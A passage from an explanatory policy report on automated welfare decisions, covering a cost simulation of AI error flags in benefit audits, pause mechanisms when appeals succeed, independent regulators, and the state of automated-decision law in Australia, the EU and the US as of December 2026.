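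Much of the advantage comes from the assumptions. With AI flags, a reviewer makes 12 checks an hour and fixes about 7.7 errors (12 × 80% × 80%). With risk scores, the reviewer makes six checks an hour and can fix errors in only three on average, even if every part checked contains one. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, the combined method stayed cheaper in most places. But AI flags alone brought between 14 and all 27 places below the limit, depending on which errors the model could detect.

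AI can't flag unreported income if nothing in the file points to it. This is why flags alone left the error rate above 6% in Massachusetts, though they quickly brought it below 6% in California. The costs are based on $40 an hour for staff, of which the state pays $30, and exclude building the system and correcting the errors it finds.

The simulation does not show whether AI review would have caught the legal errors in the earlier cases. The proposed system would compare each file with the written instructions for caseworkers, so if those instructions required income averaging, it would approve the average. The audit data also cover only households that received benefits, so they leave out people a state wrongly refused.

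That omission matters because the new penalty gives states a reason to refuse doubtful cases. Chohlas-Wood warns that extra checks could delay payments or lead to burdensome requests for documents, and wants pilots to measure both.

### Pausing when appeals succeed

An agency can decide in advance to stop cancelling benefits or collecting debts when too many people win appeals. Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub recommends an off switch that can pause cancellations for one group or for everyone, and readable logs of how the system reached each result. Without the logs, staff may not know whom a pause should cover.

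Tennessee settled 84% of timely appeals in the person's favour, which would have exceeded almost any threshold for a pause, and a pause would have forced TennCare to find out why so many appeals succeeded. In Arkansas, only nine of 196 people had won, so no sensible threshold would have stopped the formula.

The reasons for successful appeals matter as well as their number. One reasoned tribunal ruling that averaging was unlawful should have been enough for Human Services to stop using it or appeal the ruling.

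A pause means paying some people who do not qualify, and it does not repair the system. Australia's employment department paused some job-seeker penalties for more than two years. Before resuming them in October 2026, it promised "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training", according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026). Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. Publishing independent test results before the restart would have answered at least part of that objection.

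### An independent regulator

A regulator can compare agencies and demand information that claimants can't get. CMS found the household fault in several Medicaid systems, then made every state check for it. The Department of Labor also concluded that Michigan's automatic fraud findings were unlawful, but only about two years after they began.

Australia's Ombudsman failed to stop Robodebt because officials withheld evidence from it and helped shape its 2017 report. The Dutch Ombudsman criticised the benefits office three times but could not force it to change. A regulator therefore needs the power to obtain documents and code, staff who can test them, and either the authority to suspend a system or quick access to a court that can.

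### Australia in December 2026

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework and a body to monitor automation, and the government accepted both proposals. Public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop the framework.

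Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose automation, let people override high-risk decisions and provide a fast right to review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports. The bill does not appear to have gone to a vote.

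The government has proposed letting computers make "evaluative determinations" in the national disability insurance scheme, including decisions that involve discretion. iTnews reports that Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that such decisions would be harder to challenge. The proposal would give automation the legal authority that Robodebt lacked, but that authority would not make the decisions accurate.

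From 10 December 2026, an agency's privacy policy must cover any computer program that uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, a decision that could significantly affect someone. The policy must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved. The national privacy regulator's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (OAIC, 2026) confirms that simple rule-based programs count.

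The duties would cover a scheme like Robodebt, but probably would not have stopped it. The department would have had to disclose that a computer used people's earnings to decide debts, but not that it averaged those earnings. The law gives people no right to be notified personally, to get an explanation on request or to challenge a decision. Western Australia's law, in force since July, requires agencies to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain the process if asked and let them request human intervention.

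Disclosure has been poor. In 2025 the OAIC reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only 17% disclosed that they did so.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

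The Act would probably not cover Robodebt or Australia's cancellation software. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from the data it receives, how to produce an output, and its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt divided a total by a number of fortnights, and the cancellation software followed fixed steps. It is less clear whether the Act covers more complex rule-based systems, because it can cover software that reasons from encoded knowledge.

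The Dutch risk model would count as AI because its developers built it from past applications. But most of the debts came from the all-or-nothing rule, which would not count as AI whether officials or ordinary software applied it.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, whether or not the software counts as AI. But EU countries can pass laws allowing such decisions if those laws include safeguards, and the restriction may not apply if an official has a real say in the result.

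### The United States

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test AI systems for "high-impact" uses before deploying them, assess and monitor their effects, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Senior officials can waive some of the requirements.

The memorandum would have done little in the American cases here, because it is addressed to federal agencies and states run SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which describes most of these systems.

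Other federal rules restrict who may decide eligibility. Only public employees hired on merit may certify households for SNAP. A state Medicaid agency can delegate eligibility decisions only to government bodies that hire on merit. These rules limit outsourcing to private companies but do not specify how much of the work software may do. In many states, ex parte Medicaid renewals involve no caseworker.

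Claimants have therefore relied mainly on older law. Due process and federal notice rules apply whatever technology a state uses, and they helped enrollees win in Tennessee and Idaho. But a lawsuit usually starts after people have lost money or care.

States can also reduce the number of things that can go wrong. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub advises them to check the work requirement no more often than the law demands, and to accept people's own statements where possible. It also opposes using AI to decide who has complied.

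A complicated eligibility condition can be expensive to administer. Georgia's Medicaid programme with a work requirement had spent more than $54 million on administration by March 2025, about two-thirds of its total spending, and had enrolled 11,600 people by November 2025. North Carolina, a state of similar size, expanded Medicaid without a work requirement and enrolled more than 687,000.
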